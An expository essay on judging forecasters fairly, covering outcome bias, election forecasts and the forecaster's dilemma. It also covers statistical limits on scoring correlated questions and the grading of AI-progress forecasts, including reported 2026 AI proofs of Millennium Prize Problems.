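The same thing happened with gambles for money. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, a different group of students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice higher when they learned that the gamble would have failed.

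Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias in direct replication. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people. Each person saw only one ending and had to state the 8 per cent risk correctly before rating the decision. Ratings differed between the two endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original study. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that results should not count.

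### A forecast called wrong and a forecast called empty

FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71 per cent chance of winning the 2016 election, which means a candidate in her position would lose about two times in seven. Many people took the number as a prediction that she would win, and concluded after she lost that it had been wrong.

Unlike in the surgery case, nobody knows the true odds of an election, so the result is some evidence about whether a stated probability was sensible. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71 per cent chance of winning. Donald Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under that forecast as under one that gave her 99 per cent, which is a good reason to distrust the 99 per cent forecast. But his victory was less than twice as likely under a 50 per cent forecast as under FiveThirtyEight's, so it is little evidence that FiveThirtyEight should have called the race even.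 A forecast of 10 per cent for Clinton would have scored almost perfectly, but the polls of November 2016 did not justify that number.

After the 2024 election, critics complained that forecasters had been too noncommittal. Two academics, Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby, called 2024 "the year the election forecasters gave up". On the Monday before the vote, the *New York Times* average had Trump and Kamala Harris within a point of each other in six swing states, Real Clear Politics had them tied nationally at 48.5 per cent, and Nate Silver gave each an even chance. The result "was supposed to be razor thin", Recht and Weatherby wrote, but Trump won every swing state. They thought forecasters should have been able to predict this, at least in the aggregate, and they blamed the polls. Because fewer than one person in ten responds, pollsters must adjust their samples using guesses about what the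 population already believes, which they saw as a kind of punditry. They concluded that the survey industry needs a "tear-down".

Andrew Gelman replied that a 50–50 forecast is still a forecast. The weather service still issues a forecast when it puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent. Forecasters had not promised narrow results in the states either. Silver had written a couple of weeks earlier that a normal polling error of about 3 points could let one candidate sweep all seven battlegrounds. Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight, calculated that a repeat of the 2020 error would give Trump all seven and 312 electoral votes, the number he won.

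Shared error explains how a tie in the polls can lead to a sweep. Suppose seven states are tied, and the errors are as large as in the earlier three-state example (3 points shared across states and 2 points specific to each). The chance that one candidate or the other wins all seven is then about 40 per cent. If the errors were independent, the chance would be under 2 per cent.

Recht and Weatherby had a point that a 50 per cent forecast does not help anyone who wants to know the winner. Gelman also agreed with a commenter that a plain polling average gives most of what the complicated models produce. But anyone who claims that forecasters had predicted a close result is confusing uncertainty about the winner with confidence in a small margin.

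One forecaster, Harry Crane, did better. He used party registration and early voting as well as polls, and made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite, which earned him a Brier score of 0.11. If Harris had won, the same forecast would have scored 0.44, and Crane predicted that people would have called him an idiot. One election is not enough to tell whether his method is better than Silver's.

### Judging forecasters only by the surprises

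Forecasters who were right about a surprise usually get more credit than they have earned. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it and treated them as better forecasters in general. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

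Suppose ten AI breakthroughs are possible this year and one of them happens. One forecaster gives each a 10 per cent chance, and another gives each 60 per cent. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Forecast for each breakthrough | Score on the one that happened | Score on each of the other nine | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

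The bold forecaster looks five times as good on the breakthrough that made the news, but is almost four times as bad over the whole list. Judging forecasters only on the nine failures is the opposite mistake, because anyone who says that nothing will ever happen gets a perfect score.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with numerical outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can know. The outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecaster predicts the knowable part, and a second forecaster always predicts 0. The "extremist" knows as much as the best forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which makes its forecasts far too high, by 2.5 standard deviations.

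| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is the most accurate forecaster on extreme outcomes. Only a third of the variance in this simulation is knowable, so when the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast was on average about 0.67. Extreme outcomes are mostly cases in which the unknowable part happened to be large, and even a perfect forecaster will have underestimated most of them. A list of AI's biggest leaps would therefore make good forecasters look too cautious even if they had no bias. The problem shrinks as events become more predictable, and when most of the variance is knowable, the best forecaster is also the most accurate on extreme outcomes.

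Sorting cases by the forecast avoids this problem. For example, one can collect every occasion on which someone said 60 per cent and count how often the event happened. People who care mainly about extremes can also use a weighted score. For an AI benchmark, they could take every forecast, including those for years in which little happened, and score only the probabilities assigned to results above some high threshold. In the simulation, the extremist again comes last on this kind of score, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster.

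Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since proposed one.

### Two opposite verdicts on AI forecasts

Two gradings of AI forecasts, published seven weeks apart in 2026, point in opposite directions. In September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records prominent public predictions, reported that one of the five settled predictions had come true. In October, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. The table also includes the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse.

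| | Todd | AI Forecast Ledger | AI Digest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose forecasts | Superforecasters, researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd | Five well-known people | 421 volunteers |
| Main subjects | Test scores, revenue, mathematics | Jobs, general ability, one mathematics contest | Test scores, revenue, public opinion |
| Deadlines | Mostly still open | All past | All past |
| Grade | How far off | Hit or miss | How far off |
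| Verdict | Almost everyone too slow | One in five came true | Mostly close, with misses both ways |

The Ledger's hit is a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The misses are Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would surpass radiologists within five years, and three predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 per cent of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human.

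#### Whose forecasts count

Todd mostly grades the median answers of panels, which include many people who get no press attention. The AI Forecast Ledger selects "the loudest public predictions", which often get attention because they are bold. Because it selects predictions by the forecast rather than the outcome, it can soundly measure how often bold public claims come true, but it can't show whether forecasters in general expected too much.

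The AI Forecast Ledger's selection of predictions may also depend on their results. The site entered Hinton's prediction in June 2026, five years after its deadline. The other four deadlines fell in 2025, so if the site added those predictions at about the same time, their outcomes were already known too. The list also changes. It had 12 predictions in mid-August, with one of the open ones marked as on track, and 11 three weeks later, with three on track.

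Scoring forecasts as hits or misses also discards their probabilities. A person can sensibly bet on an unlikely event if the odds are good enough, so Yudkowsky need not have thought a gold medal more likely than not. Under the Ledger's rules, a forecaster can score a hit by giving a 20 per cent chance to something that happens, and could score a miss by giving a 71 per cent chance to something that doesn't.

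#### What the question was

Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The Ledger counts this as true only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of US radiologists rose 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and they are in short supply, so the advice to stop training them was plainly bad. But the number of radiologists doesn't show how accurately AI reads scans, which is what the forecast was about. Two language models checked the verdict blind and agreed with it, but their agreement adds little if both applied the same rule.

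Older evaluations also show that the choice of question matters. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened on 32 milestones by 2023, and judged the researchers "just right" while the media were calling ChatGPT shocking. A study published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on every kind of question.

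#### When the deadline falls

Most of the panel forecasts that Todd grades are still open, so they can only have missed so far by being too low. The Ledger's settled predictions have all passed their deadlines, so a bold claim that comes true a few months late is graded a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

Amodei's prediction is an example. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). The prediction still failed, because this was one company and came after the deadline, but by Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders it was only slightly too optimistic.

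#### The surprise in mathematics

Todd's strongest example of underestimation, AI's apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, is also the one most open to the forecaster's dilemma. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but we would need to see his other predictions to tell whether he showed foresight or just boldness.

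Todd is also hard on himself, calling his 7 per cent forecast of such a result by the end of 2027 "woefully off". But someone who gives 7 per cent to each of 14 possible breakthroughs should expect about one of them to happen. Todd has better grounds for criticising his FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts, which were far too low. He attributes part of the error to measuring progress in percentage points. On the kind of curve these scores follow, he says, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

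He also has a personal interest in this verdict, because critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he published his expectations in advance, and he reports the misses. Three results fell within the ranges he formally forecast, and two were far above them.

Both gradings can be right about what they cover. Panels expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, and several famous people expected AI to change whole occupations sooner than it did. The only hit in the Ledger is about a test with a fixed pass mark. Its misses about radiologists and AI agents concern work, where Todd, too, correctly expected little change by now. The AI Digest survey suggests that forecasters could have avoided underestimating test scores, since its participants came close on most benchmarks for 2025.

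### Defences against hindsight

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. Fischhoff thinks it might help to reconstruct what people could see at the time. This is possible when forecasters write down their probabilities and reasons before the event. The 2022 tournament recorded both, so we can see that people had respectable arguments for expecting spending on AI to stall.

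Writing down a probability prevents people from misremembering it later, but it does not remove outcome bias. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, all the participants had just confirmed that the operation killed 8 per cent of patients, and they still thought worse of the decision when the patient died.

If organisers fix the questions in advance, graders can't pick them to suit the results. But the list will omit breakthroughs that nobody has imagined, and it can still favour one side. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters complain that the benchmark compares AI systems, which get several attempts, with human answers given once, in 2024. They also complain that many of its questions rely on plentiful data, which suits machines. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but anyone can check these facts about the design.

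Vague predictions cause a different problem. *2025 in AI predictions*, a longer collection than the Ledger's, includes the journalist Kevin Roose's forecast that some AI company would claim to have built artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can grade that forecast by checking whether a company has made the claim. The collection also includes Anthony Aguirre's statement that humanity has a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines. No one will ever be able to check that statement, so a list of graded predictions has to leave it out, even if it influenced many people.

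Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters will make good forecasts available on far more questions. Until recently, people had to pay a team of superforecasters thousands of dollars and wait for weeks, or rely on prediction markets and Metaculus. Those cover few questions of general interest, and he thinks their resolution rules can be gamed. If he is right about AI forecasters, organisers could record forecasts on hundreds of questions at little cost. But some of the most useful questions are conditional, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Only one side of the condition happens, so nobody can score the comparison directly.

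Scoring every question, including those on which nothing happened, removes the forecaster's dilemma, but the scoring can't be finished until the last deadline has passed. It may also fail to produce a winner. Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament ended in a statistical tie between the professionals and the ten best bots. Yet when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, Wilson reports, professionals took the top four places. Someone could cite the team result to argue that the bots had caught up, or the individual ranking to argue that they had not.

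## How many independent tests a forecasting record contains

Even a fairly scored record can be too short to show who forecasts better. FiveThirtyEight's favourite won three of the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020, but someone tossing a coin would have had a 31 per cent chance of doing at least as well. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

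Their first calculation compares a skilled forecaster with the coin-tossing pundit. It assumes that the forecaster's accuracy is fixed and that the elections are independent, and finds how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of having called more of them correctly than the pundit. After one election, a forecaster with 75 per cent accuracy, which is FiveThirtyEight's record, has a 37.5 per cent chance of being ahead, a 12.5 per cent chance of being behind and a 50 per cent chance of being level.

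| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The second calculation compares probability forecasts using the Brier score. In every election, the favourite's true chance of winning is 89 per cent, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89 per cent and a rival always says something lower. The forecaster whose probability is closer to the share of elections the favourite has actually won has the better score. Against a rival who says 50 per cent, the perfect forecaster leads whenever the favourite has won more than 69.5 per cent of the time, which is 95 per cent likely after seven elections, or 28 years. Reaching the same likelihood takes longer when the rival is closer to the truth. It takes 492 years against a rival who says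 80 per cent and 2,588 years against one who says 85 per cent.

The real waits would be longer, because these figures hold only if nothing about elections or forecasting changes for centuries. But 95 per cent is a demanding threshold, and someone who has to choose between two forecasters today can reasonably rely on weaker evidence.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

Forecasters also predict every state, which seems to give fifty tests per election. Grimmer and colleagues show why it does not, with a formula for how precisely a record measures a forecaster's accuracy. In the notation used earlier, with N states and T elections:

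variance of measured accuracy = s²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + s²ρ/T

Here ρ is the correlation between correct calls in two states in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. If ρ is 0.5, fifty states count as about two independent tests, and 200 state results from four elections count as about eight. Such a correlation can come from a shared polling error, like the one in 2016 that made forecasters wrong in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania together.

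Many states are also so safe that anyone can call them, which makes them useless for separating good forecasters from bad ones. Because the national result depends on electoral votes, a forecaster who does slightly better in most states but misjudges a few large, close ones can have a better state record than a rival but a worse national forecast.

To see how much the states help in practice, Grimmer and colleagues assumed that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right and used it to simulate up to 4,000 years of elections, including the correlations between states. They then measured how long that model would take to build a clearly better record than four others, including political scientist Rachel Bitecofer's forecast The Cycle and the prediction market PredictIt.

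| Rival forecast | Years needed, scoring electoral votes | Years needed, scoring state winners | Years needed, scoring state probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 2,612 | 220 | 68 |
| *The Economist* | more than 4,000 | 1,268 | 84 |
| PredictIt | 176 | 92 | 88 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reused | 156 | 108 | 56 |

The electoral-vote column uses the average absolute error, and the last column uses the Brier score. State results help more than the paper's summary suggests. Scoring the probability for each state cuts the wait for The Cycle from 2,612 years to 68. But 68 years is 17 elections, and in the simulation it takes 14 elections to detect even a forecast that repeats the 2016 numbers every time.

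### What election modellers can answer

Modellers agree that data are scarce. Linzer, the Daily Kos modeller, wrote in 2014 that a lack of data, not of theory, was the main obstacle to better models, and suggested collecting more information about voters and states. Grimmer and colleagues object that millions of facts about voters would not add any election results. They also doubt that a good record in congressional races would carry over to presidential races, which pose different problems.

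In an updated comparison covering 2008 to 2020, poll-based forecasts were about as accurate as "fundamentals" models, which use the economy and the incumbent's record. Poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote share by 0.9 points on average, and the pooled fundamentals forecast missed it by 1.0. Nate Silver had argued in 2012 that polls were better, but they did better only in the first two elections and worse in the last two. The comparison favours the fundamentals, because it averages ten or more of those models each year, which lets their errors cancel, and compares that average with individual poll-based models.

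Vote margins, which the simulation does not score, give modellers a better test. A margin carries more information than the name of the winner, and it tests the assumption that mattered most in 2016, the size of the shared polling error. Suppose that error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. It will exceed 3.2 points in about 29 per cent of elections. A forecaster who assumes a standard deviation of only 0.8 points expects an error that large less than once in 10,000 elections, so a single bad year is enough to discredit the assumption. Choosing between 3 and 4 points takes far more elections, so a handful can identify badly overconfident forecasters but can't rank the sensible ones.

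### Twenty AI questions can amount to two tests

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked more often than forecasts of presidential elections. A panel can forecast twenty benchmarks at once and have twenty results a year later. But all twenty results depend on how fast AI improved that year, just as state results depend on the national mood. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the effective-number formula gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), so the twenty questions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Another 180 questions of the same kind would raise that only to 1.99.

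Nobody has measured this correlation properly. It is probably well below 1, because the AI Digest participants' forecasts for 2025 were too low on some benchmarks and too high on others. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty questions would count as 4.2 independent questions, and at 0.8 as 1.2.

This makes it easy to win by a wide margin through luck. Suppose two groups are equally good, but one expects faster progress than the other on all twenty questions. The group expecting faster progress wins each question whose result lands above the midpoint between the two forecasts, and results are as likely to land above it as below. If the results were unrelated, either group would win by 15 to 5 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. If the results follow a bell curve and any two have a correlation of 0.5, every score from 20–0 to 0–20 is equally likely, and the chance of a win that large is 57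 per cent.

In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI tests. If the two groups were equally good and the four results were independent, one group or the other would win all four 12.5 per cent of the time. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen 40 per cent of the time.

Todd similarly finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the past 18 months, and that AI experts did better. That order roughly matches how fast each group expected AI to progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts tend to expect more progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagree, and that the public expects less than the experts on most outcomes. When progress is fast, the groups that expected more of it will rank as more accurate, whether or not they know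 more.

### Comparisons that survive

Some comparisons are much less vulnerable to this. It helps if both groups answer the same questions, since a hard question then hurts both. If their errors on each question correlate at 0.8, the difference between their errors has only a fifth of the variance that it would have if they had answered separate questions. But pairing does not remove the effect of the pace of progress. If one group forecasts a, the other forecasts b, and the result is x, the difference between their squared errors is

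(a − x)² − (b − x)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2x)

When the first group's forecasts are higher than the second's on every question, a year of fast progress shifts all the differences in the first group's favour. If each group is higher on about half of the questions, a fast year helps both about equally, so a group that wins has probably shown some judgment about which benchmarks would move.

Spreading the questions over several years also helps, because the pace of progress changes from year to year. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years.

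| How twenty questions are spread | Independent questions they count as |
|---|---|
| 20 in one year | 1.9 |
| 10 in each of two years | 3.6 |
| 5 in each of four years | 6.7 |
| 1 in each of twenty years | 20 |

The assumption about different years is generous. Forecasters who were too low in 2022 were often too low again in 2026.

The quickest way to lengthen a forecasting record is to add questions on unrelated subjects. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts' lead on AI disappeared once questions on climate technology and other subjects were counted too. Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals also cover many subjects, so their questions provide more information than the same number of AI benchmarks. But a good record in those contests does not necessarily carry over to AI, and Grimmer and colleagues give a similar warning about elections to Congress.

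### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

In its second survey, in 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60 per cent for 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd's forecast of 7 per cent was for 2027.

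Events moved much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude, and the Lean community verified the proof the next day.

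AI had produced proofs for two of the six open problems within eleven weeks, after 25 years in which people had solved one. The chances of solving the six problems were correlated. Anyone who gave each problem a small chance and combined the chances as if they were independent would have thought two solutions in one autumn almost impossible.

#### What the question requires

Most people would now answer yes, but the official wording, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, is narrower. The question resolves "Yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) makes "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", either by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important and would probably not have existed without AI. If there are no credible reports, the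 question resolves "No".

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, read this as requiring a solution to meet the conditions for the prize itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication, normally in a refereed journal, then at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to qualify by the end of 2027, so Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2 per cent. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80 per cent for 2040.

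The question requires only a report that a solution "has been found", and does not mention the prize or the two-year wait. Its background section dates Grigori Perelman's solution of the Poincaré conjecture to 2002, when he began to post the proof, although the prize came in 2010. By that way of dating, AI found its solutions in 2026. But the report must come from the Clay Institute, which has so far come close to reporting a solution without doing so.

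Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that evaluation would follow the rules. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expected the path to human understanding to be arduous. It also defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluation, although it wrote the rules when computer-checked proofs were far less developed. MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Millennium Prize Problems* records that on 23 November the institute listed both problems as "active" and the Poincaré conjecture as solved.

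The Forecasting Research Institute, which decides how the question resolves together with the Clay Institute, could defend more than one reading.

| What counts as "Yes" | By 2027 | By 2030 | Score of a 7% forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Clay Institute welcomes an announced proof | Yes | Yes | 0.865 |
| The Clay Institute states that a problem is solved | Undecided | Undecided | 0.865 or 0.005 |
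| A solution meets every condition for the prize | No | Undecided | 0.005 |

Todd's 7 per cent was far too low as a forecast of what AI would achieve, but if the question resolves "No", it scores 0.005, which is almost perfect. Mayland's 2 per cent would score even better, while someone who had correctly foreseen the proofs and said 60 per cent would score a much worse 0.36.

The 2030 question could also resolve "No". If the prize conditions apply, a journal has to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, because the Clay rules require a two-year wait after publication. The rules allow exceptions to the usual journal requirements, but not to this wait. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, not as a conventional paper. The Poincaré prize came about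 seven years after the proof. A similar delay now would last until 2033, and the panel's 20 per cent for 2030 would then look well judged.

#### The state of the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's construction applies a smooth external force to the fluid. Liu distinguishes this from the unforced problem, which mathematicians expect to be much harder and find more interesting. The Clay Institute's official problem does accept a breakdown with an external force as an answer, and MathWorld notes that OpenAI addresses two of the accepted alternatives, labelled C and D. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the unforced equations, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released its numerical part by the time of Liu's notes.

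*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code. It finds that one lemma in the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code cannot guarantee the written argument. The computer-checked theorem could still be correct, but the written proof might need repairs before a journal publishes it. Liu mentions another dispute, over whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. These disputes could delay the prize, and with it the answer to LEAP's question, but they would be weak evidence of whether the panel had judged AI's abilities well.

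### Scoring forecasts that depend on one another

LEAP's questions for its three deadlines all depend on when, if ever, the Clay Institute confirms a solution. If it confirms one in 2029, the 2027 question resolves "No" and the other two resolve "Yes". Counting these as three separate results would give one event triple weight in any comparison of forecasters. Organisers can avoid this by averaging each forecaster's scores within a group of related questions and treating the average as a single result. For AI, a group could be all the benchmark questions that settle in the same year.

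Grouping questions with correlated results rightly makes the uncertainty much wider. Suppose one panel beats another by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score over twenty benchmark questions, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the questions were independent, the 95 per cent range for the true advantage would run from 0.006 to 0.094, which looks like a clear win. If the differences had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the range would run from −0.09 to 0.19. If the panel really were better by 0.05, its expected lead would reach the usual threshold for significance after about eight years of such results, assuming the pace of progress in each year was independent of the others.

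Even the wider range depends on an assumed correlation. Organisers cannot estimate the effect of the pace of progress from one year of results, because the pace has taken only one value. They can report the range for several plausible correlations, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so that readers can see whether the verdict changes.

It also helps to compare every panel with a trend line that the organisers published in advance. If the experts beat the superforecasters in a fast year but both do worse than the trend, the result shows only that the experts underestimated progress by less. For rare events, the rate of past events can replace the trend, but that rate depends on the period counted. One Millennium problem solved in 25 years implies about a 20 per cent chance of another solution, with or without AI, in the five and a half years to the end of 2030. Mayland objects that the problems are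 about a century old on average, and counting from when they were first posed gives about 5 per cent. The panel's median of 20 per cent matches the higher figure. Either most panellists expected AI to add little, or they expected more from AI but lowered their forecasts to allow for the Clay Institute's delays.

Nobody can tell from the published number what panellists expected of AI, because the question combined what AI would do with what the Clay Institute would say about it. One panellist might have given AI a 50 per cent chance of finding a proof in time and the Clay Institute a 40 per cent chance of then confirming it by 2030, which multiplies to 20 per cent. Another might have ignored the rules and given AI a 20 per cent chance of finding a proof. Mayland similarly said that 100 people may forecast 100 different things when a question is badly defined. People also had different information.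 Mayland's own forecast was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. He suspected others had not seen the remark or had discounted it. It proved close, but praising Hassabis for this one success would repeat the forecaster's dilemma.

Organisers could ask separately when a proof checked by a computer or independent experts will exist, and how long the Clay Institute will then take to accept it. Each question would have its own score, so a panel's errors about mathematics would no longer offset or hide its errors about procedure. On the first question, Todd's 7 per cent scores 0.865. Mayland's 2 per cent can't be graded on that question because it was a forecast about the Clay Institute's calendar.
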